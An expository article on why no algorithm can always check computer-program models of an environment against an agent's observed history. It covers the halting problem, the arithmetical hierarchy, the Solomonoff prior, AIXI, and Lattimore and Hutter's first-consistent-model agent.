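# Computability limits on agents that test environment models against observed data

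## Programs, histories and the halting problem

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which questions algorithms can settle. One of its oldest theorems limits a simple way of learning, in which an agent (any system that acts and receives feedback) compares candidate models of its environment with the data it has observed and drops the ones that disagree. If the candidates can be any computer programs, no algorithm can carry out this comparison in every case, because a program that has produced no output so far may still produce some later, and no algorithm can always determine whether it will.

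The limit matters most for the theory of universal agents, which are idealised learners that assume only that some program generates what they observe. Ray Solomonoff worked out the predictive part of that theory in the 1960s, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards with an agent called AIXI.

### Actions, percepts and models

At each step t, the agent performs an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. The history before step t is the finite sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history.

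*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a deterministic environment as a function μ that takes a history and the next action and returns the next percept. The environment is computable if some program computes μ. An environment model is then a program proposed as a guess at μ. The past percepts in the history are redundant, because the actions alone determine them in a deterministic environment, but including them makes the proofs easier to follow.

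Their definition of consistency, on which everything later depends, is short. A deterministic environment μ is consistent with the history before step t if

μ(a₁e₁…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁aₖ) = eₖ for every k < t.

In words: feed the model the record up to any past action, and it returns exactly the percept that the agent received.

Ignoring rewards, suppose an agent interacts with a box that has a left button, a right button and a lamp. The agent has pressed left, right, left, and the lamp has shown on, off, on. Model A turns the lamp on after a left press and off after a right press. Model B ignores the buttons and alternates, starting with on. Both models fit this history. Model C always keeps the lamp on, so it fails at step 2, and no later data can change that because the record of step 2 is fixed. Pressing left again would distinguish A from B, because A predicts on and B predicts off.

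Model D is hard to test because its third step may never finish. It returns "on" for step 1 and "off" for step 2. At step 3 it searches for a pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) with more than a trillion digits each, and returns "on" if it finds one. Nobody has proved that such a pair exists. After a year, D has still returned nothing for step 3, so it has neither contradicted the history nor reproduced it.

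### What counts as a program

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) gives the standard definition of a program. Turing's machine works on a paper tape divided into squares, each of which can hold one symbol. It has finitely many internal conditions and scans one square at a time. Its current condition and the scanned symbol determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. One of Turing's first examples has four conditions and prints 010101… forever, leaving a blank square after each digit.

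In the same paper, Turing encodes a machine's entire instruction table as a single whole number, so one machine can take another's description as input. He also builds a universal machine, which reads such a description and computes whatever the described machine would compute. An agent that tries arbitrary models is in effect running a universal machine on a list of these numbers.

The argument does not depend on the details of a Turing machine, such as its tape. The Church–Turing thesis, which is unproven, holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person would intuitively call computable. Lattimore and Hutter also apply the thesis to physics. If the universe is computable, the class of all computable environments is the largest one that an agent needs to consider. This is the reason for letting the candidates be arbitrary programs, but the theorems about the class hold whether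 or not the universe is computable.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the usual modern proof that no algorithm does this correctly for all programs and inputs.

Suppose such an algorithm, H, exists. A program q can then take the text of any program p as input and use H to determine whether p halts when run on its own text. If H returns yes, q loops forever. If H returns no, q halts. Now suppose q is run on its own text. If q halts, then H returned yes, so q loops forever. If q does not halt, then H returned no, so q halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

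Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It takes any proposed algorithm and constructs a program that does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program, but it is still possible to know whether some particular programs stop. A program whose only instruction is "repeat forever" never stops, and programmers routinely prove that a piece of code always finishes.

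Textbooks usually credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper, but as Hamkins and Nenu point out, the word "halt" does not occur in that paper, and Turing designed his machines to run forever. He studied whether a machine keeps producing figures. He called a machine circular if it writes only finitely many figures and circle-free if it writes them forever. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book.

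An environment model has to keep returning percepts, so it resembles Turing's circle-free machines, which print 0s and 1s forever, more closely than it resembles a program that halts. Turing's theorem that no algorithm can recognise the circle-free machines has a short proof. Suppose such an algorithm existed. We could run it on the description numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keep the machines that pass, which would list every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. We could then build a new sequence whose n-th figure is the opposite of the n-th figure of the n-th sequence on the list. Each figure would take only finitely many steps to find, because every machine on the list keeps printing. The new sequence would therefore be computable and appear on the list, say at place K. But it differs from the K-th sequence at the K-th figure, so the recognising algorithm cannot exist.

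So an agent can list all programs, but it cannot list exactly those that always return the next percept. Lattimore and Hutter similarly note that no algorithm enumerates exactly the computable environments.

### Three grades of answer

A yes-or-no question about programs, numbers or histories is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. For example, whether a name is on a printed guest list is decidable, because an algorithm can check the entries one by one and answer when it finds the name or reaches the end of the list.

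A question is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm stops when the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. The halting problem is semi-decidable because one can run the program and wait for it to stop. If it stops, the answer is yes, but waiting can never show that the answer is no, because a program that is still running might stop later.

The claim "this program never halts" is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could run a procedure that confirms halting alongside one that confirms non-halting, and one of them would eventually stop with the answer. This would decide the halting problem, which is undecidable. Observation can therefore confirm that a program halts, but no procedure can confirm in every case that a program never halts.

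For a *limit computable* question, an algorithm makes a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nothing signals when this has happened. For example, someone wondering which letter from an old friend will be the last can always guess the latest one received. The guess changes with each new letter and stays correct after the last one arrives, but the recipient isn't told that it was the last.

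For functions with numerical values, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, express the same idea with a computable function φ such that

φ(x, k) → f(x) as k grows.

The function φ is comparable to an anytime algorithm, which a user may interrupt at any stage k for a preliminary answer. The answer is close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but the user does not know how long is enough. The halting problem is limit computable because an algorithm can guess "never halts" until the program halts, then switch to "halts". The guess changes at most once, but while it is still "never halts", the user has no guarantee that it is correct.

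### Reading the quantifiers aloud

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks undecidable questions by the form of their definitions. Start with a relation S that an algorithm can decide, such as "program p has halted on input x within s steps", which anyone can check by running p for s steps. Then put quantifiers in front of it. As Leike and Hutter state the definition, a set A belongs to level Σₙ if

k ∈ A exactly when ∃k₁ ∀k₂ … S(k, k₁, …, kₙ),

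with n alternating quantifiers of which the first is "there is" (∃). Level Πₙ has the same form but begins with "for all" (∀). A set belongs to Δₙ if it has a definition of both kinds. Four levels are enough for most of what follows.

| Level | An example, read aloud | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | There is a number of steps s within which p halts on x. | Stop when the answer is yes |
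| Π₁ | For every number of steps s, p is still running on x after s steps. | Stop when the answer is no |
| Δ₂ | Program p halts on x, and program q never halts on y. | Guess, and revise finitely often |
| Π₂ | For every input x there is a number of steps s within which p halts on x. | In general, not even converge on the right guess |

Σ₁ contains the semi-decidable questions, and Δ₁ the decidable ones. Δ₂ contains the questions that are computable in the limit. If a sequence of guesses settles, it settles on yes exactly when every guess after some stage is yes, which is a Σ₂ condition. This is equivalent to the Π₂ condition that every stage is followed by a later guess of yes. A limit-computable question therefore has both a Σ₂ and a Π₂ definition, which places it in Δ₂. The equivalence requires the guesses to settle, since a sequence that alternates forever between yes and no meets only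 the Π₂ condition. In the table's example, the guess starts at no, changes to yes if p halts, and changes back permanently if q also halts.

Leike and Hutter consider a theoretical ideal useful only up to Δ₂, because that is the highest level an ordinary machine can approximate. Above it, a machine would need an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers halting questions outright.

### Silent programs

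A program is *total* if it returns an answer on every input, the Π₂ property used as an example in the table. A program is *silent* if, on some input, it runs forever without returning the next percept. Every candidate model is either total or silent, and Turing's theorem already implies that no algorithm can decide which for every model.

A program can stop printing but keep running without entering a loop, which an observer might detect by noticing that the machine has returned to an earlier state. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that prints a digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes. If there are infinitely many such pairs, which is an open question, the program prints forever. If there are finitely many, it prints its last digit and then searches through larger and larger numbers without repeating a state.

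The same pattern works for any statement of the form "for every k there is an i such that S(k, i)". In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) write a program that takes k = 0, 1, 2, … in turn, searches for a suitable i, and prints a 0 each time it finds one. Its output is infinite exactly when the statement is true. Anyone who could always tell whether such a program eventually stops printing could therefore tell whether any Π₂ statement is true.

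### Probabilities that leave room for silence

An environment model may also give a probability for each possible percept. If the program behind it can go silent, those probabilities need not add up to one. A *semimeasure* is a function ν that assigns to every finite string x a number between 0 and 1 such that

ν(empty string) ≤ 1 and ν(x) ≥ Σₐ ν(xa),

where the sum runs over all symbols a that could come next. With equality throughout, ν is an ordinary probability measure. If ν gives the lamp probability 0.5 of showing on next and 0.3 of showing off, the missing 0.2 is the probability that nothing further appears.

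The *Solomonoff prior* M is the most important semimeasure in this field. Let U be a universal machine, write |p| for the length of program p in bits, and set

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output on U begins with x.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so M(x) is the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its input is a series of coin flips. For data drawn from any computable probability measure, predicting with M makes at most E + O(√E) errors in expectation, where E is the expected number made by a predictor that is given the true measure. However, M is not computable.

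This formula includes the consistency test implicitly, because it sums over exactly those programs that reproduce the data x. Leike and Hutter describe how to approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p has finished printing x. If programs of 5 and 8 bits have finished so far, M(x) is at least 1/32 + 1/256, or about 0.035. This bound can only rise, but no algorithm can compute to any desired accuracy in every case how much the programs still running will add to it.

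*AIXI* carries the idea over to an agent that acts. It replaces M with a mixture ξ over a class of environment models ν that includes every computable one, each with a positive weight w(ν) that falls as the shortest description of ν grows:

ξ(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts ‖ actions).

The double bar means that the model takes the actions as given and assigns probabilities only to the percepts. After a history h, AIXI performs the action

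π(h) = arg maxₐ V(ha),

where V(ha) is the largest total of future rewards, with later rewards discounted, that any policy can expect under ξ once the agent has taken action a. AIXI is a mathematical definition and not a piece of software; in this form it is not even limit computable.

Neither M nor ξ removes the difficulty with model D. A real agent that runs D against its history can judge D once it lights the lamp at step 3, but until then the agent knows only how long D has been running. If it drops D, it may discard the true environment just because that environment is slow to compute. If it waits, it may wait forever. If it keeps D without waiting, it has a model that it cannot yet use for prediction. This leaves the question of what, if anything, an agent can conclude about a model that has not yet produced an output.

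## Why one model cannot always be checked against one history

The proof that no algorithm can check every model against every history is short, and a small example makes it easier to follow.

Suppose that every action and every percept is a single binary digit, and ignore rewards. An agent has taken the actions 0, 1, 0 and received the percepts 0, 1, 0. It is considering five programs as models:

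- *Echo* returns the latest action.
- *Zero* always returns 0.
- *Slow Echo* counts to a billion, one computing step per number, and then returns the latest action.
- *Goldbach* goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. When it finds one, it returns the latest action.
- *Loop* repeats one instruction forever.

The agent runs each program on the three recorded steps and gives up after a fixed total number of computing steps.

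| Program | After 1,000 steps | After 1 million steps | After 10 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Zero | Contradicts the history | Contradicts the history | Contradicts the history |
| Slow Echo | No verdict | No verdict | Consistent |
| Goldbach | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Loop | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

Zero fails because it returns 0 at step 2, where the agent received 1. Slow Echo counts to a billion before each of its three percepts, so it needs a little over three billion steps. After a million steps, its row is identical to Loop's.

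The Goldbach program is named after Christian Goldbach, who conjectured in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The program never answers if the conjecture is true, and is another slow version of Echo if it is false. A post on the blog Explaining Science (2019), updated in November 2026, lists the conjecture as neither proved nor disproved. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, confirmed it for every even number up to 4·10¹⁸. Even at one computing step per even number, the program would therefore run for about 2·10¹⁸ steps without answering. According to the project's page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*, one processor core takes about 48 minutes to test 10¹² integers near 10¹⁸. At that rate, one core would need about 365 years to cover the whole range.

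Anyone who reads the code of Loop can see that it never returns an answer. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that the Goldbach program never returns one either, so there would be no need to run it further.

### From halting to consistency

Slow Echo, Goldbach and Loop all begin with a computation that has nothing to do with the history. The general pattern takes any machine M and any input w, and produces a model E(M, w) that does the following at every step:

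1. Run M on w.
2. If that run stops, return the latest action.

Writing this model down takes only text editing and doesn't require running M. If M halts on w, then E(M, w) returns 0, 1, 0 and is consistent with the history. If M runs forever, E(M, w) returns nothing and is not consistent. An algorithm that always decided consistency would therefore decide whether M halts on w, for every M and w. No algorithm can do that, so no algorithm decides consistency. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

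The reduction works for any history with at least one step, not only the three echoes, because the model can store the recorded percepts in a table and return them in line 2. Collecting more data therefore does not help the agent.

We can also fix the model and vary the history. Let V be a program that reads the actions so far as an encoding of a machine M and its input w. V returns 0 while the encoding is incomplete. Once it is complete, V runs M on w and returns 0 if M halts. If a history's actions encode M and w and its percepts are all 0, then V is consistent with that history exactly when M halts on w. So no algorithm can check even this one program against every history.

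For any fixed program and history, the answer is either yes or no, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. The theorem rules out a single algorithm that is correct for every such pair.

### Waiting settles everything except silence

A single procedure can detect both agreement and contradiction. The agent runs the model on all the recorded steps in parallel, giving each run one computing step in turn. It stops and outputs "consistent" once every run has returned the recorded percept, or "contradicts" as soon as any run returns something else. If the agent instead ran the steps in order, a model that never returned anything at step 1 would keep it from finding a wrong percept at step 2.

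Agreement and open contradiction are therefore both semi-decidable, at level Σ₁ of the arithmetical hierarchy. The remaining possibility is that the model never produces an output at some recorded step and never outputs a wrong percept at any other. This is a Π₁ condition, because it must hold after any number of computing steps. No procedure can confirm it in every case where it holds, just as none can always confirm that a program never halts.

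The agent also cannot compute how long to wait for a program to answer. Suppose it could compute, from a program's length and the history, a number of steps within which all programs of that length that ever answer have answered. It could then run each program for that many steps and treat the unfinished ones as silent, which would decide consistency. Each length has only finitely many programs, so a longest finite wait exists for each length, but no computable function bounds these waits. For example, ten billion steps are enough for Slow Echo, but changing a few characters of the program can make it count to 10¹⁰⁰ instead.

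### A default verdict for silent programs

An engineer might accept a weaker guarantee, that the checker always stops and is right about every program that answers on all the recorded steps. For a silent program, which never answers on some recorded step, the checker may return either verdict. This seems a reasonable compromise because the program makes no prediction at that step. A time limit with a default verdict has this form. For example, the checker could run each program for a million computation steps and call the unfinished ones inconsistent.

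No checker can meet even this weaker requirement. Let C be any checker that always stops, and let h be the history of three echoes. The program D does the following at every step:

1. Run C on the program D and the history h.
2. If C returns "consistent", return the opposite of the latest action.
3. If C returns "inconsistent", return the latest action.

Line 1 requires D to use its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, and programmers use the same technique to write code that prints its own source.

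Since C always stops, D always returns an output and is therefore a total program. If C returns "consistent", then D returns 1, 0, 1 for the recorded actions and contradicts h. If C returns "inconsistent", then D returns 0, 1, 0 and reproduces h. C is therefore wrong about D in both cases.

With the million-step limit, C simulates D for a million steps. D spends all of them on line 1, because its own run of C takes more than a million steps. C then stops and returns "inconsistent". Outside the simulation, D's run of C returns the same verdict, so D goes on to line 3 and echoes the action. C has therefore rejected a correct model that needs slightly more time than C allows. If C's default were "consistent", D would go to line 2 instead, and C would have kept a model that contradicts the data.

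The programs that reproduce h and the programs that contradict it form two *recursively inseparable* sets, meaning that no algorithm that halts on every program can accept all of the first set and reject all of the second. This is true even though both sets are semi-decidable and no program belongs to both.

Adding D to a list of exceptions does not solve the problem, because the corrected checker is also an algorithm that always stops, so it is wrong about another program of the same kind. C must be wrong about infinitely many programs that answer. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a finite table of corrections would turn it into the checker that cannot exist.

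Inseparability gives a stronger result than the reduction from halting. It implies that any checker that always stops makes mistakes even about programs that answer, and one of those programs may be the true environment. The reduction alone leaves open the possibility that all the mistakes are about silent programs, where they do little harm.

### Programs that always answer

If every candidate is total, the agent can run each one on the recorded steps and compare its outputs with the percepts. This always ends, so consistency is decidable for total programs. Even D can be checked this way, because the agent can run it until it produces an output.

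But the agent needs a supply of total programs. Suppose that some algorithm prints an endless list p₁, p₂, p₃, … that contains only total programs. Define an environment δ which, at step n, runs the n-th program on the list and returns the opposite percept:

δ(history, action) = 1 − pₙ(history, action) at step n.

As in Turing's proof about circle-free machines, δ is computable and always produces an output, but it differs from pₙ at step n whatever actions the agent takes, so no program on the list computes it. Turing assumed an algorithm that recognises circle-free machines, but a list is enough here, so the argument also rules out a procedure that confirms a program is total if it is and runs forever if it is not.

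If an agent with this list interacted with δ, the history would contradict p₁ at step 1, p₂ by step 2, and so on. After a thousand steps, the agent would have dropped at least the first thousand candidates, and would never reach a correct one.

A list of only total programs must leave out some computable environment. Covering every computable environment therefore requires including silent programs, which make the check undecidable. Lattimore and Hutter argue that no algorithm can find the first computable environment consistent with a history, because no algorithm can list the computable environments.

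The agent might instead list all programs and try to filter out the ones that are not total. This is harder than the original check. Totality is *Π₂-complete*, which means that it is a Π₂ condition and that an algorithm can translate every Π₂ question into a question about totality. The translation adapts Leike and Hutter's program that searches, for each k in turn, for an i such that S(k, i). At step k, the adapted model searches for such an i and then returns the latest action, so it is total exactly when every search succeeds.

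An agent with an oracle for the halting problem could settle any single check by asking whether the waiting procedure ever stops. The same oracle would not be enough to recognise which programs are total. Restricting the candidates to total programs therefore makes each check computable, but deciding which programs belong on the list is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than the halting problem.

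### Models that return probabilities

Many environments are partly random, and a model of one has to assign probabilities to percepts. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an environment as a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The probability of a whole history is then a product over its steps. Each step contributes the probability that the environment gives to the observation and the probability that the agent gives to the action. When an agent compares several models on one history, its own action probabilities are the same for all of them and cancel out. What remains is the likelihood of the model ν:

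L(ν) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ₋₁ | a₁e₁…aₜ₋₁).

For the three echoes, a model that echoes each action with probability 0.9 has likelihood 0.9³ = 0.729. A model that ignores the actions and assigns each percept by a fair coin toss has likelihood 0.5³ = 0.125. Echo has likelihood 1 and Zero has likelihood 0. The likelihood is thus a number rather than a yes or no, and a model that gives every percept some positive probability never contradicts a history outright.

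Computing a model's likelihood can be as hard as deciding whether a model fits the history. Suppose the model is a program that tosses coins and may stop returning percepts. As with the Solomonoff prior, the agent can approach the true probability of each recorded percept from below, by adding up the probabilities of the coin-toss sequences for which the program has already returned that percept. Multiplying these bounds across all recorded steps gives a lower bound on the likelihood.

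For example, suppose a model tosses a fair coin at each step. On heads it echoes the action at once, and on tails it runs the Goldbach program. The agent soon learns that the likelihood is at least 0.125. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the likelihood is exactly 0.125, the same as for the fair coin. If the conjecture is false, the likelihood is 1, the same as for Echo. The agent can't tell whether this model belongs at the top of its ranking or far down.

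The claim that the likelihood is greater than c is semi-decidable, because the agent can wait for the lower bound to pass c, but the claim that it is at most c is not semi-decidable in general. The model E(M, w) has likelihood 1 if M halts on w and 0 if it does not, so a method that estimated every likelihood to within 0.4 would decide the halting problem.

If the model's probabilities add up to one at every recorded step, the agent can also bound the probability of the recorded percept from above, by subtracting the probability it has already found for other percepts from one. The upper and lower bounds converge on the true value, so the agent can compute the likelihood to any accuracy. Such a model is the probabilistic counterpart of a program that always produces an output.

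Even then, the agent cannot always tell whether a likelihood is exactly zero. Suppose a model gives the recorded percept probability 2^(−s) if M halts on w after exactly s steps and probability 0 if M never halts, and gives the remaining probability to the other percept. By running M for a hundred steps, the agent either finds the exact likelihood or learns that it is below 2^(−100). The likelihood is zero exactly when M never halts on w, so an agent that drops a model only when its likelihood is zero faces an undecidable question. An agent that ranks these models by approximate likelihood does not have to answer that question.

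### Agreement with every possible history

A model that reproduces the past may still be wrong about the future. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, applies to any property of programs that depends only on what they output for each input. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can decide which ones do.

Returning the same percepts as Echo on every history is one of these properties. The model E(M, w) behaves like Echo exactly when M halts on w, so an algorithm that decided this property would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Consistency with one recorded history is another of these properties, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it either.

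The quantifiers in the two questions show how their difficulty compares, which the theorem does not. When a model agrees with a finite past, the agent can confirm this by running it. Agreement with Echo everywhere is a Π₂ condition, because it requires that for every history there is a number of steps within which the model returns the latest action. The construction that shows totality is Π₂-complete also shows that this condition is, because the model in that construction returns the latest action whenever its search ends. The agent may find a wrong percept by running a model on more histories, but it can never confirm this way that none will come.

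This remains a problem even if the model is total. For example, a program could test at step n whether the even number 2n + 2 is the sum of two primes, and return the latest action if it is and the opposite action if it isn't. Each step has only finitely many pairs of primes to try, so the program always answers, and the agent can check it against any history. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have verified enough cases to show that the program matches Echo for roughly the first 2·10¹⁸ steps. It matches Echo at every step if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

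Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that depend on a program's text or running time. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a model returns an output on a given history within a thousand steps, and time limits rely on this.

### Worst cases and typical cases

These worst-case results prove that every method fails on some programs, but they do not show that typical candidates are hard to check. Echo, Zero and Loop are easy to settle by reading their code, and the Goldbach program is hard only because it contains an open problem in number theory. For some ordinary software, engineers can automate the proof that a program stops. For example, the T2 Temporal Prover could establish that certain routines in Windows device drivers always return.

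The halting problem does not strictly apply to physical computers, because their memory is finite, but this is of little practical use for programs in general. A deterministic program confined to a fixed memory must either stop or return to an earlier configuration, which would reveal the loop. But a memory of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible configurations, a number with about 300,000 digits, and the observer might have to wait that many steps for a repetition.

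The program D is also an unusual environment, because its author must know the checker to write it. Lattimore and Hutter discuss a similar environment, which contains a copy of the agent's own policy and rewards every action except the one the policy picks. They point out that this is a single environment, about as complex as the policy. It would be a problem if the world were adversarial, but they think the world generally is not. They make an exception for environments that are themselves learning agents, where each side might have to grow more complex without limit to keep up with the other.

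## An agent that acts on the first model that fits

An agent that could always tell whether a model is consistent with its history could learn to act well, on average, in every deterministic computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter proved this in 2011 by defining such an agent, and also proved in the same paper that no computable policy can match it.

The agent works from a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … of all deterministic computable environments. On most steps, it finds the first environment on the list that is consistent with the history and takes the action that would be best if that environment were the true one. Occasionally, it ignores its model and chooses actions at random for a while. Choosing the first listed hypothesis that fits the data is an old idea in learning theory, which Mark Gold called identification by enumeration.

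### Measuring the shortfall

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount function gives the reward rₖ at step k a weight γₖ. The value of a policy from step t onwards is

V = (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …).

A policy's value is a weighted average of future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Under geometric discounting, γₖ = γᵏ for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. The shortfall at step t is the highest value any policy could achieve from the current history minus the value of the agent's policy.

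A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if its shortfall tends to zero in every one of them. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if its average shortfall over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows. The weak standard allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of steps on which they occur tends to zero.

Both standards compare the agent only with the best it could still do. If its first action leads to a state with no reward and no way out, every policy is equally bad from then on, and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter think no general theory of learning can avoid this in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

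### Why the agent explores in bursts

Suppose a machine has a left and a right button. In model A, left always gives a reward of 0.5 and right gives nothing. Model B is the same until the agent presses right three times in a row, after which right always gives 1. If B is the true environment but A comes first on the list, the agent presses left and receives 0.5, as A predicts. It could do this forever without seeing evidence against A, because the two models' predictions differ only after three right presses in a row.

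At step n, the agent therefore starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n. The burst lasts about log n steps, and the agent chooses each action by a fair coin toss. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the bursts never stop for good, but they soon become rare. With natural logarithms, on average, the first million steps contain about 14 bursts, which take up at most about 110 steps in total.

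Single exploratory steps would not be enough. If the agent decided separately at each step whether to explore, with probability 1/n at step n, the chance of exploring at both steps n and n + 1 would be about 1/n². These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the agent would explore twice in a row only finitely often, and it might never press right three times. Bursts of any fixed length would fail in the same way if the reward required a longer run.

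AIXI has no such bursts. Hutter had conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not, because it stops exploring in some environments. Lattimore and Hutter believe that adding bursts would make AIXI weakly asymptotically optimal, but they did not prove it.

### Why the choice of model settles

Under geometric discounting, the agent is, with probability 1, weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments (their Theorem 11).

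The proof begins with the chosen model's position on the list. This position never decreases, because a model that has contradicted the history once will always contradict it. It also never passes the true environment's position, because the true environment never contradicts the history. The chosen position can therefore change only finitely many times, so from some step T onwards the agent uses a single model ν, though it cannot know that T has passed.

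The model ν may still be wrong, so the proof must show that acting on it does little harm. Suppose it does harm, meaning that the average shortfall from following ν keeps returning to some level ε > 0.

1. The shortfall is then at least ε/4 at a substantial share of steps. With probability 1, bursts begin at infinitely many of these steps.
2. Discounting makes distant rewards almost worthless, so a shortfall of ε/4 must come from differences in the near future. If the agent followed the truly best policy for h = ⌈log(ε/4) / log γ⌉ further steps, some percept would contradict ν.
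3. During a long enough burst, the coin tosses follow that policy for h + 1 steps with probability 2^(−(h+1)). This probability is small but the same for every such burst, so over infinitely many bursts the tosses follow the policy at least once, with probability 1.
4. The history then contradicts ν. But the agent keeps ν forever after step T, so this is impossible.

Acting on ν is therefore as good, on average, as acting on the truth. The bursts take up a vanishing share of the time, so the same holds for the agent itself. The model can still be wrong about things that no longer matter, such as what would have happened if the agent had pressed right at step 1.

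The theorem doesn't bound how long learning takes, and the proof allows for extremely slow learning. Take γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.4. Then h is 22, and if only one sequence of actions reveals the error, a burst reveals it with probability 2^(−23), or about 1 in 8.4 million. The expected number of bursts in the first n steps is about log n, so the agent would need about e^8,400,000 steps, a number with some 3.6 million digits, before the expected number of bursts that reveal the error reached one. Lattimore and Hutter say that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

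### What a halting oracle would add

Lattimore and Hutter give two reasons why their policy is not computable. It depends on random sequences, which determine when it explores and which actions it takes when it does. It also has to find the first environment consistent with the history, and no algorithm can do this.

A physical source of noise could supply the random sequences. They can also be fixed in advance if they pass every computable test for randomness, but no algorithm can generate such a sequence. An ordinary pseudo-random generator would not work, because a computable environment could run the same generator and hide rewards from the agent.

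The search for a consistent environment is the harder problem. With a halting oracle, the agent could complete each finite check and determine whether a program would return a percept on any particular future history. But the oracle would not let it identify the total programs needed to form the list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, ….

The agent can do without that list, though this goes beyond the 2011 paper. It could go through all programs in order, use the oracle to find the first that reproduces the history, and assign zero reward wherever that program returns no percept on an imagined future. The agent never has to go past the true program, so its choice still eventually stops changing. The chosen program may fail to return a percept on histories that never occur, but if a burst led to one of them, the agent would detect the failure with the oracle and drop the program. Random bits and a halting oracle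 should therefore be enough for the argument of Theorem 11. This is consistent with Leike and Hutter's later theorem that some limit-computable policy, related to an exploring agent called BayesExp, is weakly asymptotically optimal under suitable discounting.

### Every computable policy fails somewhere

The undecidability of consistency rules out an agent that relies on testing models. Part 2 of Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 8 also rules out a computable agent that learns just as well without testing them. It shows that no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, whatever the discount function.

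Let π be any computable policy that chooses between left and right. Define an environment μ by

μ(history, action) = 1 if action ≠ π(history), and 0 otherwise,

where the output is the reward. To compute it, the environment's program runs π on the history and pays for the other button. Since π is computable, so is μ. The best policy in μ receives 1 at every step and π receives 0, so the average shortfall is 1, the largest possible.

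This argument does not apply to the first-consistent-model agent, because that agent is not computable. An environment that contained a copy of it would not be computable either, and so would not be in the class.

The same argument appeared earlier in philosophy. Rudolf Carnap had tried to develop an inductive logic, a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Hilary Putnam took the programme's aim to be a universal learning machine and offered a proof that no such machine can exist. In 1963, Putnam proposed that such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable.

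*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short modern proof that no method meets both conditions. For any computable rule that assigns probabilities to the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the rule gives probability at most 0.5. The sequence is computable because the rule is, but the rule's predictions never converge on it.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After k ones in n bits, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. If ties go to 1, the sequence built against it starts with 1. The rule then assigns probability 2/3 to another 1, so the next bit is 0. The probabilities are now equal again, so the third bit is 1. The sequence keeps alternating 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which is easy to predict, yet Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

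A mixture of all computable predictors meets Putnam's first condition, but Sterkenburg points out that it fails the second because it is not itself computable.

### How complex a good predictor must be

A computable method that cannot learn every pattern might still learn all the simple ones. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, examined how complex a predictor must be to do this. He defined the complexity of a sequence as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor as the length of the shortest program that computes it. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it.

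For every computable predictor p, there is a sequence on which p is wrong at every step, because a program can run p and print the opposite of each bit it predicts. That program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than p. A predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

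Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. The rule "always predict 0" learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros. But every simple predictor also fails on some simple sequence, as this rule does on 1, 1, 1, ….

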